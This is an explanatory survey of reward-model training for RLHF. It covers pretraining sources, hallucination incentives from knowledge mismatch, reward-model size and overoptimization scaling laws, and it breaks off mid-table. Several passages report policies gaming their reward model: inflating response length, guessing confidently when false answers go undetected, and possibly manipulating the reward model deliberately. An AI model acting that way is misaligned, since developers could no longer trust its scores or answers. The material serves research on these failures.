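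Across the four policies in the main experiment, the larger POLAR model's averages were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than WorldPM's, and even the smaller one beat WorldPM each time. But WorldPM had no access to the reference answers in its better setting. On InternLM3, the 7-billion-parameter reward model with references and no pretraining scored 60.8, about the same as WorldPM's 60.5. References may therefore be worth using, with or without POLAR, if a developer can get them cheaply.

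### Does POLAR improve with scale?

The researchers trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and fitted two power laws to the validation loss:

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible. Both formulas fit closely, with an R² of about 0.99. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the loss by 9%, and ten times as much compute would reduce it by 8%. If N counts individual parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

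This loss measures how well the reward model tells language models apart, so it can't show whether POLAR's gains would be limited to some kinds of judgment, as WorldPM's were. Both released models are also outside the range of sizes used in the fit.

Cost is another reason for caution. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could write and label about 850,000 comparison pairs for roughly $5,700, or less than a cent per pair. If a GPU-hour costs $2, pretraining the larger POLAR model would cost about $320,000, enough for nearly 50 million such pairs. This comparison doesn't settle which is better, because the labels would reflect GPT-4o's preferences and mistakes, and uncurated pairs did little to improve the Skywork models. But POLAR needs to be compared with cheap machine labels as well as expensive human ones.

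### Learning from ordinary web text

Fan and colleagues propose a method for which they used only 11 million tokens, about 300,000 times fewer than POLAR. They split each passage of web text about mathematics into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. They treat the true continuation as the better response and the continuations of the other passages in the batch as worse ones.

Training on web text alone raised the RewardBench 2 score of a model initialized from the Llama 3.2 3B base checkpoint by up to 7.7 points, with gains of 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. But the models began near chance. Five untrained reward heads averaged about 26%, so the trained model probably reached about 34%. Malik and colleagues got 64.9% from the larger Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint with ordinary preference data. Web text improved the model, but not enough to make it a good general reward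 model.

The gain depended on wrong continuations that were hard to reject. When the researchers split passages only between sentences, the gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this is because their sentence-based method discarded many passages and filled the batch with unrelated ones. When they split passages mid-sentence, many of the wrong continuations came from nearby parts of the same document.

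In the reinforcement learning experiments, a web-trained reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct raised a small Llama policy's accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as the 41.9% reached with the Skywork 8B reward model. The control, the same Qwen model with an untrained head, raised it to 39.9%, so only 2.1 of the 15.2 points came from training on web text. Fan and colleagues see their method as the reward model's version of midtraining, a stage to run before training on curated comparisons. That seems a better use for it than replacing those comparisons.

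The strongest benchmark result of 2026 comes from reward models that judge text about images. Li and colleagues took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as the color of a fence from red to blue. The original and edited captions have almost the same length and style, so the reward model has to check them against the image. They froze a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and trained only a linear head on one of its middle layers. It scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. With a frozen model, training on the edited captions gave scores 3 to 5 points higher than training on the same number of pairs from a curated preference dataset.

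The researchers did use labeled data to choose the layer, and the same Qwen model scored 4.7 points higher on another benchmark when they simply asked it to judge the responses. More seriously, a good score did not guarantee useful choices. When the new reward models picked the best of 16 captions, the captions mentioned nonexistent objects about as often as the policy's ordinary output. The researchers then retrained the head on the policy's own responses, labeled by an automatic checker. This reduced the share of captions with such errors by 5.1 points, although the retrained head scored lower on VL-RewardBench. Pretraining comparisons can be free, but these results suggest that a developer should finish training on comparisons between the policy's own responses.

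*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to score individual steps of reasoning, using neither step labels nor checked final answers. The model was competitive with supervised ones.

### Letting a reward model label its own data

A developer with a few human comparisons can train a reward model on them, then use it to label more pairs. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), the model labels new pairs, the developer keeps the labels the model is most confident about, and training continues on the larger set. The results came close to those from the same amount of human-labeled data. *GRAM-R²* (2025) applies self-training at a larger scale to a generative reward model. Self-training can make a model's judgments more consistent, but it cannot correct a bias that the first model was already confident about.

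### Signals from users' conversations

Users often react to a chatbot's answer in their next message without being asked to rate it. *WildReward* takes these reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers used a language model to sort the reactions by level of satisfaction and dropped the unclear ones, which left 186,000 examples.

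Each example is a single response with a level from 1 (rejected) to 4 (clearly satisfied), so the researchers did not need comparison pairs. The reward model estimates three probabilities: that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the sum of these probabilities plus 1. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the best of eight earlier reward models reached 62.8%. On the original RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. It started from Qwen3, a newer checkpoint than the other models used, which may explain some of its success. For the same number of examples, feedback from ten times as many users gave better results, an advantage a small team of annotators cannot match.

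User reactions also contain a systematic error, because people complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the rate at which the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is right, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

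*WildReward* trains the final reward model directly on its data. A developer could also use such data for an intermediate stage, much as PMP uses votes, and then train on a smaller set of careful comparisons. The large effect of 572 labels suggests that this final set should cover refusals.

### Starting from the comparison text or another reward model

A preparation that takes far fewer resources is to train the language model on the text of the comparisons before using their labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. They first trained the strong model to predict the next token in the responses from the preference data, which made it a better reward model. In the 2021 PMP experiments, by contrast, language modeling on Reddit text made almost no difference. The 2023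 training may have helped because its text was closer to the final task, but the 2023 study also differed in using a weaker model's labels.

Developers can also start from a finished reward model. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) first trains a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continues training it on comparison pairs, so the second stage starts with a reward head that already works. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) improves an existing Skywork reward model with a new training method. *IsoVRBench* trains one video reward model from an ordinary Qwen2-VL checkpoint and another from VideoReward, which had already learned from human preferences. The first uses no human labels, yet it beats VideoReward by 3.8 points on one benchmark and trails it by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three others. Starting from a finished reward model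 saves work when the new task is similar, but the new model may also keep the old one's shortcuts. VideoReward, for instance, overrates the two video generators it saw in training and underrates two new ones.

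## What goes wrong when the reward model and the policy know different things?

A reward model gets most of its factual knowledge from its starting checkpoint. If the policy's knowledge differs, its outputs may contain claims that the reward model cannot evaluate reliably. Reinforcement learning could then reward false claims or penalize true ones.

### Where does the argument come from?

Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. According to *Llama 2*, this avoids a mismatch that could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. The paper's section on reward modeling does not test this choice against another.

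Meta's argument also supports starting the reward model from any checkpoint in the policy's lineage, not just a chat checkpoint. Meta wrote that the shared knowledge comes from pretraining, which the base checkpoint has been through too. The Factuality results from Malik and colleagues are consistent with this, since the reward model started from the Llama base was only 1.3 to 4.4 points behind those started from its post-trained descendants.

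A few months before Llama 2, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a related argument in a talk at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. In one of his examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, an SFT dataset pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". This teaches the model to answer from what it knows if it learned the fact in pretraining, but to answer confidently without knowing if it didn't. The people who write these examples usually can't tell which facts the model has learned, and the same problem arises when a larger model writes them.

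Meta may have run into this problem with its smaller chat models. It drew several responses per prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model, kept the ones the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. Some of those responses probably contained facts the smaller models had never learned.

Reinforcement learning could avoid the problem because the policy generates its own responses. Goldberg (2023), in an essay expanding on Schulman's talk, argues that made-up answers will score badly in the long run, so the policy will learn to rely on what it knows or abstain. But this works only if the scorer can recognize a made-up answer. Schulman noted that labelers often lack the information to check a claim, and a reward model trained on rankings doesn't learn how much better one answer is than another.

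An example using the Bradley–Terry loss shows how these two weaknesses combine. Suppose labelers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a false answer 95% of the time. If "I don't know" scores 0, the ideal scores are 2.9 for the correct answer and −2.9 for the false one, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the policy is more than 50% likely to be right. If the labelers miss many errors and prefer "I don't know" to the false answer only 60% of the time, the false answer's ideal score rises to −0.4 and the threshold for guessing drops to about 12%.

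### When does guessing pay?

A simpler example shows how good the reward model has to be at detecting errors. Suppose a policy's answers are right 40% of the time. A true answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A false answer costs 3 points if the reward model detects the error, but earns 1 point if it doesn't. If the reward model detects false answers with probability q, the average reward for answering is:

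0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−3)] = 1 − 2.4q

Abstaining gets more reward than guessing only if the average reward for guessing is negative, which requires q, the share of false answers the reward model detects, to be above about 0.42. If the reward model detects 30% of false answers, guessing gets an average reward of 0.28, so the policy learns to guess. At 60%, the average falls to −0.44 and the policy learns to abstain.

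The threshold depends on how often the policy is right:

| Chance that the answer is right | Detection rate above which abstaining pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 75% or more | Abstaining never pays |

A reward model that detects fewer than a quarter of false answers rewards guessing even when the policy is always wrong.

An average of 40% can also hide large differences between questions. The policy might know 40% of the answers for certain and none of the rest. If it can tell the two groups apart, any detection rate above 25% is enough to teach it to abstain on the questions it doesn't know. Schulman said language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question.

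In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained real policies with similar rewards. They used PPO to train Llama 2 7B on questions with known answers, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but when abstaining scored 0, it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The rewards came from the known answers, so every error was detected, and the policies behaved as this kind of calculation predicts.

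### What if the policy knows something the reward model doesn't?

A reward model can also mistake a true answer for a false one. If p is the chance that the policy is right and f is the chance that the reward model marks a true answer as false, the average reward for answering becomes:

1 − 4 × [p × f + (1 − p) × q]

The expression in brackets is the share of all the policy's answers that the reward model marks as false, rightly or wrongly. Answering has a higher expected reward than not answering if this share is below a quarter.

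Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time about an obscure subject, but the reward model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the reward model marks 30% of the answers as false at random, answering earns an average reward of −0.2, so the policy learns to withhold its answers even though 90% of them are right. If the reward model marks only 10% as false, answering earns 0.6 on average, but the policy would earn just as much by making everything up.

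On subjects that the reward model doesn't know, the outcome therefore depends on how it scores unfamiliar claims by default.

### How do reward models score unfamiliar claims?

Kang and colleagues found that the score a reward model defaults to on unfamiliar questions depends on its training data. They trained Llama 2 7B to score correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0, using two versions of the data. In both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version and all incorrect in the second. As new questions became less familiar, the scores moved toward 1 with the first version and toward 0 with the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

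They then tested how this affects a policy that writes biographies and summaries of film and book plots. They trained one reward model on responses from GPT-3.5 and another on responses from Llama 2 7B, using the same prompts. A fact-checking program called FActScore labeled both sets, and each response gained 2 points for every true fact and lost 3 for every false one. With these rewards, including a fact raises the expected reward only if the fact is more than 60% likely to be true.

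The table shows the share of facts that were true after each kind of training.

| Task | SFT only | PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses greatly overrated responses about unfamiliar topics. GPT-3.5's responses could include correct facts that Llama 2 7B had not learned, so the reward model learned to give high scores to claims it could not check. The other reward model was trained on Llama 2 7B's own responses, which mostly contained errors when the topic was unfamiliar, so it learned to give such claims low scores.

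The two PPO policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. For example, the SFT model described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as a story about a yellow dog and its owner. The policy trained with the more cautious reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

Both reward models and the policy started from Llama 2 7B, so sharing a checkpoint did not prevent a reward model from favoring hallucinations. Whether it favored them depended on the source of its training responses. Knowledge may not be the only reason the source mattered, because Llama 2 7B's responses also resemble the policy's in style and length. Training a third reward model on responses from another 7-billion-parameter model with similar accuracy would help separate these explanations.

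Meta also trained its reward models largely on responses from its own chat models, and it collected new comparisons with the latest versions before each round of training. This may have helped as much as the matching checkpoint. But people labeled the comparisons and could have missed errors that a fact-checking program would catch.

### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

More recent evidence comes from prompted judges, which are chat models instructed to grade responses. They aren't trained as reward models, but like reward models, they have to judge claims from what they know.

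Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked financial professionals to write 160 difficult questions with long answers. The experts also graded 1,200 responses from language models, including some to hard questions from MT-Bench, an existing chatbot test. Without a reference answer, language models acting as judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly.

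Difficulty could explain part of this result, since responses to questions the judge can't answer correctly probably also contain subtler errors. If difficulty were the only cause, though, giving the judges an expert's answer should have helped much less than it did, and it largely solved the problem. People also found some questions hard to grade, and they labeled some responses "Not sure" in the dataset published with *No Free Labels*.

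*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar failure in law. Three language models took a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. A prompted LLM judge gave grades that differed substantially from the examining committee's. The LLM judge may have lacked legal knowledge, but it may also have had different standards for a good legal argument, so this is weaker evidence than the finance study.

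This problem may be worse for a trained reward model, because an ordinary one has to produce its score in one pass, while a prompted judge can work out its own answer before grading. But a reward model can learn from its training comparisons to give lower scores to certain kinds of claims, as one trained by Kang and colleagues did.

### How well do reward models recognize false claims?

The 475-prompt Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 tests trained reward models directly. Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, the best ordinary reward model was the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which picked the accurate response out of four 84.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, did so 75.5% of the time.

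The training data affected these scores much more than the stage of the starting checkpoint did. Five post-trained checkpoints produced reward models that scored between 69.1% and 75.4% when trained on the Tulu comparisons, but only 60.2% to 63.2% when trained on the Skywork ones. The two reward models built from each checkpoint started with the same knowledge, so those trained on the Skywork data seem to have made less use of it. The Tulu dataset is more than three times as large, which could explain part of the difference.

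*Llama 2* also contains weak evidence that knowing more facts isn't enough to predict annotators' preferences. When prompted to judge the helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of them, while Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed on 63.2%. GPT-4 very likely knew more, but it had not been trained on the annotators' preferences.

RewardBench 2 scores probably overstate how well reward models detect errors on obscure subjects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled the responses, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which the two disagreed. The benchmark therefore contains few facts that strong language models don't know, which are the facts on which a knowledge mismatch would do the most damage.

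The benchmark also includes many errors that Malik and colleagues instructed models to make. Reward models were worse at detecting errors that arose naturally, which are the kind a policy mostly makes during reinforcement learning.

None of these scores can be used as q in the example above, because picking the best of four responses is a different task from recognizing one false answer. A developer could find out whether a reward model encourages guessing by measuring how often it scores "I don't know" above a confident false answer.

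### Does a reward model from another lineage make a worse policy?

Malik and colleagues concluded from their PPO experiments that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. The policy always started as the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The reward models below were all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, so they differ mainly in starting checkpoint and preference data. A range covers two reward models with the same settings.

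| Reward model's start | Preference data | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 59.5–60.3 | 53.0–53.6 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |

With the Tulu data, starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT lowered the policy's score by 3.1 to 3.9 points. With both datasets, the drop was 4.6 to 5.9 points, nearly all that PPO could have gained. The drop remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325.

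But Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct differ only in their post-training. Both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint, so they inherited the same pretrained knowledge. The result is a good reason to be careful about using a reward model from another post-training branch, but it isn't evidence for Meta's argument about hallucinations.

Other results also count against missing knowledge as the cause. The Llama Instruct reward models scored about a point higher on Factuality than the Tulu SFT ones trained on the same data. They also chose better responses in best-of-16 sampling from the same Tulu SFT checkpoint. If they had lacked the knowledge to judge that policy's responses, they would probably have chosen worse ones. The problem seems to start when PPO changes the policy in response to their scores.

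Shared style may be part of the explanation. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own starting model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same preference data. A reward model started from Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style, at the expense of the skills that the nine tests measure. The researchers did not check whether this happened.

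The spread of the scores may also be a cause. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning depends on both its accuracy and how much its scores vary between a policy's responses. Two reward models can rank 16 responses equally well and still give PPO signals of very different strength.

The prompts in the preference data affect the policy's score separately from the starting checkpoint. PPO trained the policy on Tulu prompts. When the reward model was trained only on Skywork data, the policy scored 1.0 to 1.9 points lower than policies whose reward models were also trained on Tulu data. This loss is smaller than the one from changing the starting checkpoint, and it can't come from a difference in pretraining, because the Skywork-only reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy.

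Fan and colleagues found that a Qwen-based reward model can train a Llama policy well in mathematics, so a reward model from a different lineage can still work, at least in that domain. Mathematics depends less on remembered facts than biographies do, so this result doesn't rule out a problem with factual claims.

To test Meta's argument, a researcher would have to train reward models from two pretrained families on the same comparisons and use each to train a copy of the same policy. The researcher would then compare the two policies on questions that only one of the reward models' starting checkpoints can answer. If knowledge mismatch causes hallucinations, each policy should make up more answers to the questions that its reward model's checkpoint can't answer. Average scores on general tests could easily miss this effect.

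### What if both models have the same blind spots?

A reward model initialized from the policy's own checkpoint also shares the policy's mistakes. If both models learned the same false date for a battle in pretraining, the reward model will probably give a high score to answers that include it. Matching the models' knowledge protects the true claims the policy has learned, but it doesn't help correct the false ones.

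Suppose the policy in the earlier example is still right 40% of the time, and half of its false answers are misconceptions and half are guesses. A reward model from the same checkpoint might detect 70% of the guesses and none of the misconceptions. Its overall detection rate would be 35%, so guessing would earn more reward than abstaining. A reward model from another family, with different misconceptions, might detect half of each kind. Its detection rate would be 50%, high enough for abstaining to earn more reward than guessing. However, it might also reject some true answers that only the policy knows.

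These numbers are invented. Two families pretrained on much of the same web text could share many misconceptions, so choosing another family might help only a little. It can also bring in different values, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma showed.

A reward model with the same knowledge as the policy can still improve accuracy in some cases. Because a policy samples its words at random, it sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. The reward model could learn to prefer the right answer, and PPO would then make the policy give it more consistently. The reward model could also teach the policy to leave out claims that neither model knows to be true, which is roughly what happened in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Neither improvement adds facts that the models lack.

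### How can developers supply the missing facts?

Reference answers help most directly. They largely corrected the judges' failures in the finance study, and they made trained reward models more accurate in the POLAR experiments. Goldberg proposed a similar approach in 2023, in which a separate model compares the policy's response with one written by a person. This model only has to check whether two texts agree, so it needs much less knowledge of the subject.

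References take work to write, and they can also mislead the reward model. If the policy adds a true fact that the reference leaves out, the reward model may count it as an error, because the policy again has knowledge that the reward model lacks. References therefore work better for questions with a definite answer than for open-ended ones.

A rubric, which lists what graders should look for, is more flexible because many different responses can satisfy it. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested one with a prompted judge that graded long financial tasks. With the rubric, the correlation between the judge's grades and human experts' grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627. Some of this gain may come from a weak comparison, because someone without financial expertise wrote the judge's quality-rating prompt. Even with the rubric, the judge was far less reliable than trained human graders, whose scores correlated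 at 0.965 with the lead expert's.

Developers can also use references only to label the reward model's training data. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025), a language model is given the correct answer and rates from 1 to 5 how likely the next part of an unfinished answer is to contain a hallucination. The reference makes these labels more reliable, and the reward model trained on them doesn't need a reference for each new prompt. But it still can't look up a fact it lacks, so at best it learns which kinds of claims are risky.

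Retrieval works in a similar way but doesn't need a person to write the answer. Kang and colleagues used FActScore, a program that looks up sources and counts the true and false facts in a response. They considered it too slow and expensive to score every response during PPO, so they used it to label the reward model's training data, which has far fewer responses to check. Li and colleagues used an automatic checker in the same way for image captions.

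If neither model has learned a fact, the reward model needs the sources when it scores a response. Schulman suggested that policies retrieve and cite their sources, which would also make responses easier to verify. The reward model could then check whether the cited passage supports the claim, though it would still have to assess whether the source is trustworthy.

Matching checkpoints also helps less when the policy can search the web. The policy can then use facts published after its pretraining ended, which a reward model from the same checkpoint will lack. If the reward model is given only the final response, it may give a low score to a correct statement about last week's news. Giving it the documents that the policy retrieved would remove much of this mismatch, whichever checkpoint it started from.

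## Does a reward model have to be as large as its policy?

A reward model that starts from the policy's checkpoint is the same size as the policy. Many developers assume that a reward model should be at least that large. To test this assumption, the table lists sizes from published systems in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

| Date | System | Reward model | Policy | Is the reward model at least as large? |
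|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | 6B | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Not for the 175B policy |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's first RLHF chatbots | 13M to 52B | Same size | Yes |
| July 2023 | *Llama 2* | Up to 70B | 7B to 70B | Yes, if Meta used the largest |
| September 2023 | Qwen | Same size as the policy | Several sizes | Yes |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 671B | Yes |
| May 2025 | WorldPM | 72B | 32B | Yes |
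| July 2025 | POLAR | 1.8B and 7B | Up to 32B | No |
| December 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72B | 8B and 14B | Yes |

Six of the eight projects fit the claim, so it describes common practice fairly well. But the two exceptions also produced better policies, so it isn't a requirement. Equal size is often just the easiest choice, because the developer already has the checkpoint. Leading labs rarely publish the sizes of their current reward models, so the recent rows mostly describe open projects.

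### Why might a larger reward model be better?

A larger language model usually knows more and understands complicated text better, and a reward model made from it keeps much of that knowledge and understanding. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct. Scores on the original RewardBench rose from 92.0 at 7B to 93.2 at 14B, 93.6 at 32B and 95.2 at 72B. The smaller models relied more on a response's style and less on its overall quality.

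A larger reward model can reach the same accuracy with fewer human comparisons. On the curve that Bai and colleagues fitted in 2022, going from 8B to 70B parameters adds about 1.5 points of accuracy, as much as collecting 2.75 times as many comparisons. The curve also implies that a developer with plenty of comparisons can make up for using a smaller model. It is only a rough guide, because it comes from older models of up to 52B parameters.

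PMP did not noticeably help the smallest models in 2021, and it may also add little for very large ones. When the Nemotron team started a 72B reward model from WorldPM instead of the ordinary Instruct checkpoint, it scored higher early in training but finished about a point lower, at 94.1.

A weak reward model is also easier to exploit. In the Nemotron experiments, a policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its scores by writing longer responses. With the 72B reward model, response length stayed much more stable.

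### Why might a smaller one be enough?

Judging a response can be easier than writing it. Many people who couldn't write a good speech can tell which of two speeches is better. Judging is no easier when it requires solving the problem first, as with the finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues used. But many differences between responses, such as a missed instruction or a rambling answer, are easy to see.

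InstructGPT is the best-known case of a small reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single 6B reward model for all three policies. They thought a 175B reward model might reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for PPO's value model. Using one would also have greatly increased PPO's compute requirements. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies, though the paper gives no scores for this comparison.

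The InstructGPT results show that a 6B reward model can improve a policy 29 times its size. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT policy's responses to those of the original 175B GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Some of that gain came from SFT, but labelers also preferred the policy to the 175B SFT checkpoint. It remains unclear whether a stable 175B reward model would have improved the policy more.

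Instability now seems to be less of an obstacle to training large reward models. The Nemotron team trained its 72B reward model for one epoch with an ordinary recipe, and DeepSeek started reward models from a 671B checkpoint.

### What does the extra size cost?

At two bytes per weight, a 70B reward model takes up 140 GB of memory and an 8B one takes up 16 GB. During reinforcement learning, the reward model only scores responses, so its weights don't change.

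PPO's value model is more expensive because it has to learn. A common setup for training with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. If the developer starts the value model from the reward model, the two have the same size, and the cost of a large reward model multiplies:

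| Memory needed | 8B reward model | 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, scoring only | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Value model of the same size, in training | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Total with PPO | 144 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Total with GRPO, which has no value model | 16 GB | 140 GB |

These totals leave out the policy, the frozen copy of it used for the KL penalty, and working memory. On 80 GB GPUs, the PPO total requires at least 2 GPUs for the 8B models and 16 for the 70B ones. GRPO needs a ninth as much memory for the same reward model. This may be one reason the Nemotron team could use a 72B reward model to train an 8B policy. A PPO user could also start the value model from a smaller checkpoint than the reward model's.

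Computing time depends on the sizes of both models, and shrinking the reward model saves a smaller share of it when the policy is large. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. With GRPO and an 8B policy, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one would raise total operations about 2.5 times. With a 70B policy, replacing a 70B reward model with an 8B one would save only about 18%.

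The extra time can be shorter than these figures suggest, because a reward model processes all the tokens of a response at once, while the policy generates them one by one. For reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* also removes the reasoning and scores only the final answer, so the reward model processes far fewer tokens than the policy generates.

### Can a larger policy exploit a small reward model more?

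Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published the first systematic test of this question. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the 6B model. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling.

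As optimization continued, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. The gold score followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimization, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors undo it. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its value is β × d.

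For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is 7.4. If β is 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is 20. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With a larger reward model, the policy could therefore change more before its gold score started to fall, and the score peaked higher.

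They also optimized a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward scores was almost the same. If relative size mattered, the larger policy should have exploited the reward model more. The 6B policy started out better and gained less from optimization. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

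This suggests that the reward model's quality matters more than its size relative to the policy. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Their gold judge was also itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect any errors that the judge shared with the smaller reward models. They also warn that the pattern may not hold if future policies become able to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

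A developer can improve a small reward model by training it on more data instead of enlarging it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and training for four epochs instead of one did not help.

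Collecting new comparisons during training may also help. If a developer divides the run into k equal stages by retraining the reward model on new responses, the formula predicts that the final gold score will rise by β × d × ln k. Small reward models should benefit most because their β is larger. This prediction depends on simplifying assumptions, and the researchers did not test it.

### What does the 2026 revision add?

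Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar setup with newer models to study how the number of comparisons limits the gain. They proved this upper limit for a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread in the responses' true quality, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect selector can only pick the best of these, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ × √(2 ln n) above the mean.

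This limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The allowed divergence should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less divergence than this leaves information unused, while allowing more risks overoptimization.

The reward model's size can still matter even though it does not appear in the formula. The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of all the others, so the comparisons provide no information about new responses. A real reward model judges new responses using knowledge from pretraining. Larger models usually have more of this knowledge, which is one of the main arguments for using them, and the theory does not account for it.

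The experiments used a 70B reward model to provide the gold scores. The researchers trained 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B reward models from Qwen3 base checkpoints on up to 300,000 comparisons between responses from one 4B policy. They then used each reward model to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, the highest gold score in best-of-n sampling closely followed a + b√(ln M) at all three sizes, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. A plain logarithm fit the 0.6B results almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

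The 0.6B reward model could therefore improve the output of a policy about seven times its size. But Aouad and colleagues used only one policy size, and they selected or reweighted the policy's existing responses instead of training it. Their results support collecting more comparisons for small reward models, but they don't change the earlier finding about policy size.

### How much did larger reward models improve trained policies?

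Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13B policy with 13B and 70B reward models. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a larger mix of datasets. All of the models started from Tulu 2, the Llama 2-based predecessor of Tulu 3.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 sampling | GSM8K after PPO | All tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
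| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
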